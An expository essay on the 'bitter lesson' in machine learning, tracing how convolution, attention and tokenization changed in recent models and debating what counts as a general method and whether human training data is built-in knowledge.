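Some developers have gone further and removed the separate image network, as in Gemma 4's 12-billion-weight model. This model cuts images into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single table of 35 million weights, adds the patch's coordinates and passes the result to the language model. For sound, the smaller Gemma models use filters spaced to match human hearing, followed by a network of 305 million weights. The 12-billion model uses neither and takes in raw sound in slices of 40 milliseconds, each a list of 640 numbers.

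On a test of translating speech from six languages into English, the 12-billion-parameter model, which has no sound network, scores 41.5 on average. The next smaller Gemma, which kept its sound network, scores 41.0 with less than half as many weights in its main layers. Google DeepMind rightly calls the larger model's result competitive, but the model needed to be much larger to achieve it without a sound network.

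In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two series of language models at 11 sizes. In one series, a pretrained Vision Transformer processed the images first, and in the other, image patches went straight into the language model. At the largest compute budget in the fit, the series without the encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same error on text with images. But its error fell faster as compute increased, and the extrapolated curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, with a range from 4 × 10^21 to 10^22. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent large model, used about 10^25 FLOPs.

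The forecast in its general form lacks a prediction like this one, which gives an amount of compute that many companies can afford. The prediction could still fail. The image network stayed the same size while the language models grew, so a larger one might move the crossing point, and the calculation assumes that both curves have the same floor. Models without an image network should catch up first on science and mathematics problems, which depend mostly on text and simple diagrams, and much later on describing photographs or reading text in images. What these models learned looks a lot like the image network their designers had removed, because their early layers came to process the image. Chen and colleagues made one allowance for pictures by letting patches of the same image influence one another in both directions, while text could only draw on what came before it. The benefit of this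 allowance grew with compute.

### Attention

In an attention layer, the network computes three vectors for each token (a word or a piece of one), called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three tables of learned weights. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, and then takes an average of their values in which the best matches count most. In symbols, with d for the length of each query and key:

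Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension, d, and softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a network is processing "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", and "it" has a score of 2 with "cup", 1 with "shelf" and 0 with "fell". If we ignore the other words, softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "it" is about two thirds "cup". Attention computes these weights anew for each sentence, whereas a convolutional layer uses the same weights for every input after training.

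Attention began in machine translation, where a system has to work out which words in one language correspond to which in the other. Smerity noted that by 2016 attention models were discovering these correspondences without human help. He added that no automatic search for better architectures had been able to come up with attention itself, so people had to invent it. The 2017 transformer, which keeps attention and drops most other machinery, was also a translation system at first. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how it then became the model of choice for other language tasks and was later applied to images.

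Attention lets the network learn which tokens matter to which, but its design fixes that tokens interact in pairs, that the same learned weights apply at every position, and that the network keeps an exact record of everything it has processed so far. The formula itself contains nothing about order, so it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Language models get some information about order because each token can draw only on earlier ones, but designers have usually added more.

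The most common way to encode token order is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between a query and a key depends on the angle between them, so the rotation makes the score reflect how far apart the tokens are. Designers choose how fast the vectors rotate. Recent models have loosened this structure to different degrees. Gemma 4 uses full RoPE in layers that attend to nearby text, but rotates only a quarter of each vector in layers that attend to all of the text. Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, replaces RoPE with a correction for distance that it learns from data (Raschka, *Inkling Architecture Benchmark Notes*). Kimi K3 uses no position encoding in any layer and is, to Raschka's knowledge, the first frontier model to do so (*Kimi K3 Architecture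 Notes*).

Attention takes a lot of compute because it compares pairs of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and a text of a million tokens has about 500 billion. Designers responded by restricting which pairs a layer compares, though a researcher who took the bitter lesson as advice might have waited for cheaper chips. In Gemma 4's larger models, five of every six layers use a sliding window, so each token can draw only on those shortly before it. Inkling has the same proportion, with a window of 512 tokens in 55 of its 66 layers. A sliding window builds in the assumption that nearby words matter most, which the Vision Transformer had dropped for pixels.

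Linear attention is a more thorough change. If designers leave out the softmax, the result for a query q is the sum of each earlier value v multiplied by the match between q and the corresponding key k. The sum can be rearranged:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the network can keep it as a running total, add each new token to it and then discard the token. The total stays the same size however long the text is, so the work per token no longer grows with the text. In a layer whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, the total is a table of 16,384 numbers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes several refinements. In early versions, old information faded at a rate set by the designers, while in some later ones the network learns from the text how much to discard.

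Linear attention stores earlier text in a table of fixed size, which can't hold everything. According to *HydraHead* (2026), this limits how well models with only linear attention can find something far back in a text or copy it exactly. *Priming* (2026) reports the same weakness in state-space models, which also carry a fixed-size summary. Developers have therefore settled on hybrids that keep full attention in some layers. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 with linear attention in 69 layers and full attention in the other 24, or about every fourth layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same three-to-one pattern in the Qwen3.5 models, and state-space layers combined with a few attention layers in Nemotron-H.

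These are large models, not small ones whose designers had to save compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion weights, the most of any open model at the time. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company says that its changes to attention, together with other improvements to the design and the data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from linear attention alone.

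Convolution has also come back, this time in language models. Each layer of Inkling has four small convolutions, for a total of 264, and each convolution mixes a token with the three before it. Kimi K3's linear layers use convolutions of the same width. These may be part of the reason Kimi K3 works without position encodings, since both a convolution and a running total depend on the order of the tokens. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines Lab published no test of Inkling without its convolutions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute.

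### Tokenization

A language model's tokenizer is a separate program that cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list. Many tokenizers build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new piece. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 to compress data, and translation researchers later adopted it to handle rare words.

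Suppose the tokenizer's sample of text contains "rain" six times, "train" four times, "trail" three times and "tail" twice. The most frequent pair is a + i, which occurs in all 15 words.

1. Merge a + i (15 times) into "ai".
2. Merge r + ai (13 times) into "rai".
3. Merge rai + n (10 times) into "rain".
4. Merge t + rain (4 times) into "train".

If the designers stop here, the list contains the single letters and these four pieces. Now the tokenizer meets the word "strain". It starts with s, t, r, a, i, n and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them:

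s t r a i n → s t r ai n → s t rai n → s t rain → s train

The model receives "strain" as two numbers, one for "s" and one for "train". The split is based on letter frequencies in the sample, not the word's meaning. The number for "train" doesn't indicate that the piece contains an "r", so the model can learn the spelling only from other evidence in its training data.

Tokenization fixes the units of text before the model learns anything. It also fixes how compute is divided across the text, because each piece gets one pass through the network whether it is easy or hard to predict. The Gemma 4 tokenizer has a list of 262,000 pieces and a rule that always splits numbers into single digits, which reflects what people know about arithmetic. Designers also choose which languages to favour. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compared tokenizers on 100 languages and found that a piece covers 4.3 bytes on average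 for Gemma 3 but 3.2 for Kimi K2, partly because Kimi K2's designers gave so much of their list to Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Designers have little theory to guide such decisions. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) examined small language models with 18 tokenizer designs and three vocabulary sizes, and its title states the result. If designers can't tell in advance which tokenizer is good, tokenization looks like an ideal case for Sutton's advice to let the system learn what works.

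The simplest way to follow that advice is to feed the model bytes, as Google researchers did in 2021 with ByT5. A byte has only 256 possible values, so no list of pieces is needed. But at 4.3 bytes per piece, a text becomes 4.3 times as long, and full attention compares about 18 times as many pairs. Most of that computation goes into bytes that are easy to guess, such as the "n" after "strai".

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, dealt with this by grouping bytes according to how predictable they are. A small model estimates the probability p of each possible next byte, and the system uses these probabilities to compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one byte has a probability of 99 percent and one other has the remaining 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If 16 letters are equally likely, as might happen at the start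 of a word, it is 4 bits. The system starts a new group when the entropy is high, and the large network runs once per group instead of once per byte. Predictable text therefore takes less computation, which can be used for a larger model instead.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained byte-level models with up to 8 billion weights on as many as 4 trillion bytes, and were the first to match tokenized models at that scale with byte-level ones. When they held the compute used to run the models fixed, the byte-level models also improved faster with scale, because the byte groups and the network could grow together. In the forecast's terms, a method with less built-in structure had caught up and had the steeper slope.

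Designers still chose the rule for starting a new group. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced the H-Net, which learns that rule too. One part of the network processes the raw sequence, a second decides where to draw boundaries and passes on a shorter sequence, a large main network processes the result, and a last part restores the original length. All the parts train together, so the system adjusts its boundaries to lower its prediction error. Designers now supply only the network's layout and the idea behind it, that text has a hierarchy of units.

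Leading models have nevertheless kept fixed tokenizers. Gemma 4 uses the same one as Gemini, Google's main commercial model, and Inkling starts by looking up each token in a fixed table. The contrast is sharpest in the Gemma model with 12 billion weights, which takes in raw sound and nearly raw pixels but still receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 262,000. Switching is difficult in practice because a company's data, software and earlier models all depend on its tokenizer. That difficulty might explain why developers have not switched, even if fixed tokens are no better.

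### Removed, replaced or kept

The thesis led one to expect the same thing in all three cases, namely that designers would build in less as compute grew. The results differ:

| Choice | What designers fixed | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution in image recognition | Nearby pixels belong together, and a pattern means the same everywhere | Removed from most of the largest systems, apart from the patches |
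| Full attention in language models | Every token can draw directly on every earlier one | Partly replaced by windows, linear attention and small convolutions |
| Tokenization | The units of text | Kept |

Convolution lost out, as expected, but not for the expected reason. Sutton's causal claim implies that it should have lost because its gains levelled off, and Smith and colleagues found that they had not. It is also debatable whether Sutton predicted this outcome, since his essay contains both praise for convolutional networks and advice against building in symmetries. A reader could have used it to forecast either that convolution would stay or that it would go.

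The record on attention is mixed. Position encodings have become weaker, as expected, and Kimi K3 has none. But designers have also set windows of 512 tokens and ratios of three to one by hand in some of the largest published models. A defender of the thesis could say that these restrictions exploit computation, since they let a model handle longer texts on the same budget. That may well be true, but the same person could have called full attention the general method that won if it had survived unchanged. For attention to test the thesis, the defender would have to say now whether the fixed windows and ratios will disappear as chips get cheaper.

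Tokenization is the clearest case so far in which the bitter lesson's prediction has not come true. Defenders can still argue that tokenization will disappear in the long run, but a lack of compute is becoming a weak explanation for the delay, because byte-level models matched tokenized ones in 2024 with far smaller compute budgets than those of today's leading models. Defenders could make their claim testable by setting a deadline, for example by predicting that by the end of 2030 the best model with published weights will work from bytes and learn its own units.

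## What makes a method general

If tokenizers do disappear by 2030, defenders of the bitter lesson will say that a piece of human knowledge has lost to a more general method. If tokenizers survive, someone will probably point out that byte-pair encoding is a general compression algorithm that learns its list from data. Critics call the second move reclassification, and their charge has three steps:

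1. Every system that has won contains a good deal of human design.
2. Once a system has won, people call its design general and stop counting it as human knowledge.
3. A victory for human design can therefore never count against the thesis.

### What the winning systems contain

Critics' strongest material in Sutton's essay is that it praises convolution but rules out built-in symmetries. One possible defense is that the vision methods researchers have discarded, such as edge detectors, specified which features to detect, while convolution specifies only that the network detects the same features everywhere in an image. But convolution also assumes that nearby pixels are related, and Sutton includes space with symmetries in his list of things not to build in.

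In his 2019 reply, Brooks predicted that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. The Vision Transformer's success counts against this prediction, although that network still used the same weights for every patch. Brooks is still right that a fair comparison would count all the human ingenuity a solution needs, as well as the ingenuity it saves.

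Brooks extended the argument to speech and language in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Speech recognizers usually cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques engineers had developed to fit more calls onto a telephone wire. Image networks receive pixels arranged in a grid, although a camera delivers them as a stream. Language models receive tokens, and the transformer they are built on is, in Brooks's words, "a massive amount of human-generated architecture". Some of this engineering has since been dropped, as in the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, which takes in raw sound. Brooks also grants that in speech and vision it was critical to leave as much as possible to learning, which is close to what Sutton claims.

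Three years before Sutton's essay, Smerity proposed a strict standard for what counts as human design, under which anyone who imposes an architectural decision that the network could not have learned is hard-coding a feature. By this standard, locality and weight sharing are hand-made features, just as edge detectors are. Smerity thought most architectures were as specific to their tasks as hand-made features had been, and asked whether anything is generic in a field that tailors a model to every task.

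Smerity mentions a DeepMind experiment that began with a fully connected layer and evolved it into something close to convolution, though only on very simple datasets. Under Smerity's rule, the evolved layer contains no hard-coded features, while an identical layer designed by an engineer contains two. Sutton might well accept this, since he wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". But then nobody can tell whether a layer contains human knowledge just by inspecting it, because the answer depends on whether a person or a search found it.

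The first step of the charge, that winning methods contain human design, is true because no learner can generalize without some bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalization to another apart from consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts his proof that a learner without bias can do no better than memorize. After the numbers 2, 4 and 6, such a learner has no reason to expect 8 rather than 31. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems. Finding human design in a winning method therefore refutes only a version of the bitter lesson that demands no human design at all, which these results already rule out.

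### How a design changes sides

In *Beyond the Bitter Lesson*, Sussmilch argues that the phrase "leveraging computation" is so loose that people can claim afterwards that almost any winning strategy supports the lesson. One of his examples is asking a language model to reason step by step. This fits the lesson because the model writes more text and so uses more compute, but it also conflicts with the lesson because the instruction passes on a human idea about how to think. Sussmilch concludes that the thesis is falsifiable in principle but too vague to predict much.

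A careful researcher can reclassify a design as general or specialised without noticing. In *The Bittersweet Lesson*, Hill (2024) tries to explain why transformers outperform recurrent networks on language. Words that depend on each other are usually close together, and across many languages the most common distance is one word. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, are biased towards such short distances. Transformers lack this bias, yet they perform better. Hill's explanation is that a good general model easily learns common patterns from the many examples it sees, so a bias towards those patterns helps little and makes the rare long-distance cases harder to learn.

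So far this is an argument for building in less. But Hill also says that self-attention is a very useful inductive bias. He then describes it as "essentially a search mechanism", because it considers many possible meanings of a word such as "flies" in parallel. On that description, the success of attention supports the bitter lesson, since Sutton recommends search. But attention is the same under both descriptions, and "search" in this loose sense would cover almost anything, including the discarded vision methods, which Sutton himself describes as "searching for edges".

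### Four definitions, four designs

People who call a method general may mean that it works in many domains, that it contains little information about any particular domain, that it keeps improving with compute, or that designers can remove it later without loss. The definitions disagree about convolution, attention, tokenizers and hand-written chess evaluations (rules by which a program scores a position, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file):

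| Meaning of "general" | Convolution | Attention | Tokenizer | Chess evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in many domains | Yes | Yes | Mainly text | No |
| Contains little domain information | Depends on the measure | Mostly | The algorithm does, the finished list does not | No |
| Keeps improving with compute | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Only as part of a search program |
| Removable without loss | Yes, in large image systems | Not yet in leading language models | Possibly | Very nearly |

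One definition calls a method general if it works in many domains. Anyone can apply this definition before a contest by listing where a method already works. AlphaZero looks like a good example. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it learned Go, chess and shogi with the same network architecture, search and training algorithm, and DeepMind changed only the layers that take in the position and output the move. But the book also says the three games may differ less than they seemed to, in which case AlphaZero had mastered something closer to one domain than three.

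Counting the domains a method works in can also mislead if done early. In 2017 the transformer was a translation system, and a strict count would have classed it as narrow. Researchers tried it on pictures and sound largely because it had worked so well on text, so its breadth is partly a result of its success. *Learning to Play* notes that general game-playing programs, which can take up any game from its rules, usually trade playing strength for that generality. If they still lost to specialized programs after decades of cheaper computation, that would still count against a thesis about broad methods.

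One criterion for generality is that a method contains little domain information. In principle, one can check this by reading a design before anyone runs it, but the result depends on how information is measured. Convolution contains very little if the measure is length of description, since two sentences cover it, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation had roughly 8,000 features, as Nielsen notes. But convolution contains an enormous amount if the measure is how much a design rules out, because a layer cut from 100 million adjustable weights to nine can no longer compute most of what it could before. Designs also can't be ranked on a single scale from less structure to more, because locality and weight sharing are separate assumptions and a network can have either without the other.

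Researchers have no agreed measure of how general a method is. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that the field lacks descriptors for comparing architectures precisely without testing them, and that matching an architecture to a dataset is largely trial and error. But when two designs are identical except that one lacks a particular assumption, that one has less built in. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, identify one such assumption in the transformer. Most schemes for encoding word order are fixed, not learned, and reflect the human belief that nearby words matter more. A model without the scheme is more general in this sense than the same model with it, and this is clear before training starts.

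Sutton himself describes general methods as those that keep improving with more compute, which makes the thesis true by definition. If a method counts as general when its error has no floor as compute grows, and as knowledge-based when its error has one, the general method must eventually win, whatever the facts about chess, speech or chips. Even a method full of human knowledge would count as general if its error had no floor, so its success would also confirm the thesis.

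Which methods lack a floor, and whether every domain has one, are still empirical questions. Sutton's claim that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily" could be false, and on this definition it is the essay's only empirical content.

*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) suggests measuring scalability as the gain in performance per unit of added compute while the structure stays fixed. Researchers can measure this in advance, but only up to the amount of compute they have. They also have to decide whether to measure one component or the whole program. Hand-written chess rules take a fixed amount of calculation per position, so extra compute doesn't improve them. But a program that combines those rules with search can examine more positions on a faster machine and play better.

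**Removal without loss.** Convolution can be removed from most of the largest image systems without loss, and *the bitter lesson six years on* describes an audio network that also dropped it. Hand-written chess evaluation can be removed with almost no loss. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, kept theirs for a few years after adding a neural network, then deleted it because its slight benefit didn't justify keeping a quarter of the program's code.

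This definition makes rules about rooks almost as general as convolution, and attention less general than either. That ranking is backwards, because Sutton expects human knowledge to become something designers can discard without loss. Nobody can apply the test until someone has tried removing the structure at scale, so removability works better as a prediction about a structure than as a reason to call it general.

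### Less structure, not none

Sutton's wording is often comparative. He says that deep learning systems for speech rely "even less on human knowledge" than the statistical systems they replaced. If the thesis compares rival methods, human design in the winner counts against it only if the loser contained less. Smerity similarly concedes that designing architectures is more general than designing features.

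The most developed version of this defence comes from Hyung Won Chung, who worked on language models at Google and then OpenAI. In a 2024 *Stanford CS25* lecture, he sums up 70 years of AI research as a move towards methods with weaker assumptions, combined with more data and compute. He treats structure as a shortcut that helps while compute is scarce but becomes a bottleneck later. He thinks there is a best amount to add at any given time, since a method with the least possible structure might need more compute than anyone has. He says researchers should remove the structure later but rarely do, because they can publish a paper about adding structure but not about removing it.

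Chung's example is the original transformer, which had one stack of layers to process the input (the encoder) and another to generate the output (the decoder). GPT-style models use a single stack for both. Chung turns the first design into the second by removing four differences. The two-stack model has a separate attention mechanism linking output to input, and each stack has its own weights. Its decoder layers get information about the input only from the encoder's last layer, and its input words can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

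Separate weights made sense for translating English into German, but they make less sense in a chatbot, where each answer becomes part of the next input. Letting input words attend in both directions raised scores on a question-answering test by perhaps 20 points in 2018, as Chung recalls, but made little difference in the larger models he tried later. In conversation, it also forces the model to process the earlier text again at every turn.

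Chung also reports a contrary result. When his team at Google trained both designs to follow instructions, they spent nearly all their time on the single-stack model and about three days on the two-stack one, yet the two-stack model gained more. He suspects that the academic tasks they used, with long inputs and short answers, happened to suit the two-stack model's separate weights. He thought of this explanation after seeing the result, but others can test it by checking whether the advantage shrinks on tasks with long answers.

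Chung also says that what is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now", which is harder to test. If he is right, poor results now cannot count against a method that someone has called general, and a promising method looks just like a bad one. Researchers can tell them apart by training the method and one that currently performs better with several amounts of compute, then checking whether the gap narrows as compute increases.

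Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected in 2019 that the comparison also depends on data. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes Welling's reply to Sutton, which starts from the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that comes from wrong assumptions, and variance is the error that comes from having seen one particular set of examples rather than another. For squared error, and leaving out noise that no method can predict,

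expected error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a straight line for predicting rents has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 40/n, where n is the number of flats in the data, and a flexible curve has no bias but a variance of 400/n. Their expected squared errors are equal when 4 + 40/n = 400/n, which gives n = 90. The line predicts better with fewer than 90 flats, and the curve predicts better with more.

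Compute does not appear in this calculation, so a faster computer does not improve the curve if there are only 50 flats. Welling therefore argued that human knowledge has to fill the gaps where data are scarce. His example was self-driving cars, whose designers need to supply some understanding of physics. In chess and Go, a program can turn compute into data by playing against itself. A car company can do that only with a simulator, and somebody has to put the physics into the simulator or find the data to learn it from. A defender of the bitter lesson can reasonably add "given enough data" to the thesis, as long as the condition also applies when the general method wins.

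### Which chips exist

How much a method "improves with compute" depends partly on the hardware, because chips do some calculations far more efficiently than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is neural networks. Most of their ingredients existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. A researcher who measured in 1990 how well neural networks scale would have been using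 hardware poorly suited to them.

Knowledge-based methods also benefited from luck. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the 1990s, worked well for logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks, and that most of the special AI computers built in the 1980s were also better suited to logic. Some of the early dominance of hand-written rules, like some of their later decline, may therefore have had little to do with their merits.

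If generality is defined by scaling, whether a method is general can depend on the hardware. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of parts better than convolution does. According to Hooker, they run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapses on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. By the scaling definition, they aren't general on today's chips but might be on others. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about current chip design, since companies optimize chips for transformers and may neglect rivals such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps.

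*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* disputes how much hardware mattered. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used fairly modest computing power, and a company of Google's size could have afforded it years earlier if anyone had known the design, though it would also have needed more than a million labelled pictures. On this view the bottleneck was human design. That is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument than the hardware lottery is, because falling prices would have done little until somebody worked out which network structure to use.

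The two explanations can both be partly right, and both weaken the link between how well a method scales and how little human knowledge it contains. Capsule networks and convolutional networks both contain human ideas about images, but convolutional networks happen to consist mostly of arithmetic that chip companies have made efficient to run.

### Clarification or rescue

Researchers often refine a term after a surprising result, which is fine if they apply the new meaning to methods that lose as well as those that win. For example, defenders credited the bitter lesson when convolution beat hand-made features, and again when the Vision Transformer beat convolution. The comparative reading allows both claims because it ranks methods by how many assumptions they build in. Hand-made features build in the most, followed by convolution, attention over patches, and fully connected networks. The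 thesis predicts that the best systems will build in less as compute grows, so convolution can beat hand-made features and later lose to attention.

Defining a general method as one that "contains little domain information" also causes trouble in language models, where developers have moved from full attention to more restrictive layers as compute grew. A defender who answers that these layers are general because they make better use of compute is making an ad hoc rescue, switching the definition to "improves with compute" just when the first definition would count the layers as less general. To make this a clarification, the defender would have to name some restriction on attention that would not count as general even if it outperformed the alternatives.

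Hill's essay explains a past success by calling attention a form of search, but it also offers a rule for new designs. Under this rule, designers should leave out any bias whose basis a human expert could discover in the data, because the model can discover it too. Anyone can apply this to a new design before training it. In 2024 Hill applied it to language and called any bias towards nearby words needless. The short convolutions in Inkling and Kimi K3 are such a bias. They may turn out to contribute little, but Hill used the rule to make a prediction that could be wrong.

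*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) criticizes the debate over scale and structure for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. The charge that researchers relabel methods as general once they succeed is also mostly assertion, but it would be easy to test. Someone could collect little-known designs from ten years ago, some of which later caught on, and ask one group of researchers to sort them into "general" and "knowledge-based" from technical descriptions alone. A second group would also see the results. If the second group labeled more of the successful designs "general", the difference would measure the amount of relabeling.

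## Whether human data counts as built-in human knowledge

Designers give a language model no grammar, dictionary or list of facts, and apart from the tokenizer, little in the network is specific to language. Because training also takes an enormous amount of compute, many people see language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson so far. In a talk on the subject, Rogers quotes an old joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek that his recognizer got better every time he fired a linguist, and language models seem to support it.

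Nearly everything a language model learns comes from people. Developers usually train a model in three stages. It first learns to predict text that people wrote and developers selected. It then learns from experts' worked answers and from people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, it practises on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, which people also prepared. So although designers may have left their own knowledge of language out of the network, other people's knowledge still comes in with the data.

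### The loophole

In his essay, Sutton warns researchers against relying on "their human knowledge of the domain". Rogers, who works on language processing, points out that millions of other people wrote the training text. Read literally, the warning doesn't cover those writers' knowledge, which leaves what she calls a giant loophole for handcrafted training material.

Rogers starts from the undisputed premise that any model learns more easily from better data, and argues that people are the only source of good language data. If relying on human knowledge holds a system back, that dependence should be a critical weakness of language models, yet they work better than anything before them. She thinks readers went wrong by generalizing from chess and Go. A game-playing program can make its own data and choose which positions to practise, and the information it gets is uniform in quality. Text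 has to be written by someone first, developers have to take what exists, and its quality depends on what the writer stood to gain. Larger models needed more text as well as more compute, so scaling made the dependence on people worse.

Rogers also objects to how developers choose training text. They try different mixtures and keep the one that does best on benchmarks they picked beforehand. In older, symbolic AI, a programmer wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and Rogers sees little difference between that and sampling hundreds of examples of each pattern. In both cases a person decides which skills the system needs and supplies the material. But someone picking examples only has to recognize when the task has been done well, not know how to do it as the programmer did.

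Rogers's other example is weaker. OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Rogers takes this as a sign that even a company with so much talent does best with task-specific human knowledge, but access to the problems does not show that OpenAI trained on them. She also mentions reports that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access, though she is wary of any result from a closed system.

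Brooks had made a similar point in 2019, when he argued that labelling pictures for a network builds in human knowledge just as much as designing a processing stage by hand does. His example was an image network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour in different kinds of light. An engineer could build in a processing stage for colour, or people could collect and label a vast number of pictures until the network learned to judge colour itself.

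Brooks is right that the human work has moved, but the new work requires different knowledge. The engineer has to understand how perceived colour depends on light, whereas a labeller only has to type "stop sign". Sutton complained that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and labelling avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to describe those contents.

Counting all human data as built-in knowledge would rule out two of Sutton's four cases as well as language models. Speech recognizers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and image networks from pictures that people had labelled, so only chess and Go would still show general methods beating human knowledge.

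### Sutton's forecast for language models

In Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He thought that whether they are a case of the bitter lesson depends on whether they will reach the limits of their data and lose to systems that get more data from experience. He expects that they will. Language models would then be another instance of the lesson, but on the losing side. Adding human knowledge made them better, which felt good, but a more scalable method would have overtaken them.

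Sutton uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing what happens and receiving a reward, repeatedly, for as long as the system runs. A model trained on text learns what a person said in a given situation, while an agent that learns from experience finds out what happened after it acted. The agent can therefore discover that it was wrong even if every person would have made the same mistake.

Later in the interview Sutton said that "weak methods", an old name for search and learning, had "just totally won", and he included language models among the gratifying results. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast recorded in 2026, he called language models a positive example of the lesson because they could absorb the internet and improve with scale, and a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger.

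Language models can both support the Bitter Lesson and conflict with it if the thesis is comparative. They contain less hand-written knowledge than the grammars they replaced, and more human knowledge than an agent that learned everything by itself. But this reading would also let a defender claim support from either outcome. If language models stay ahead, the defender can say that learning worked better than hand-written linguistic rules. If they fall behind, the defender can say that learning from experience worked better than learning from human data. Sutton avoids this objection only because he has said in advance which outcome he expects.

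Sutton was less committed to the lesson in general. Patel asked whether it would still hold once millions of AI researchers could handcraft solutions. Sutton answered that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. If he meant that, he no longer predicts that the lesson will hold in every domain, but he still makes the historical claim and a narrower prediction about language models.

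In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) supported that prediction by arguing that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system had already been used in training or soon would be, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs.

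AlphaProof supports the claim that experience can dwarf human data, but it fits badly with something Sutton told Patel five months later. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice because people get locked into it. AlphaProof's designers started from human knowledge and did not get locked into it. A successor that starts from nothing may one day beat AlphaProof, as AlphaZero beat AlphaGo, but that would show only that human proofs were unnecessary in the end.

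### The case for starting with human text

In a reply recorded a week after the interview was published, Patel defended language models by borrowing AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without it. Patel argued that a model that has learned to imitate people is similarly a good starting point for learning from outcomes. By then, developers had used training on outcomes to bring language models to gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knew how to do that without human text.

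Human text reduces the compute needed at the start, when learning from rewards alone is least efficient. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem and learns only whether its answer was right. If a model that has never seen human text succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will need about a billion attempts on average to get its first success to learn from. A model that has read mathematics textbooks and succeeds once in ten attempts will need about ten. Even then, each result provides little information for the compute used, since a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit and Patel notes that a single attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

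Patel accepts that this advantage will probably disappear with enough compute. He expects AI systems eventually to find a learning method that needs no human knowledge to start with and outperforms anything trained on it. But he thinks human data will by then be unhelpful rather than harmful. He also thinks language models will reach human-level general intelligence first and build their own successors. He and Sutton therefore agree about the long-run outcome but disagree about whether language models are a step toward it.

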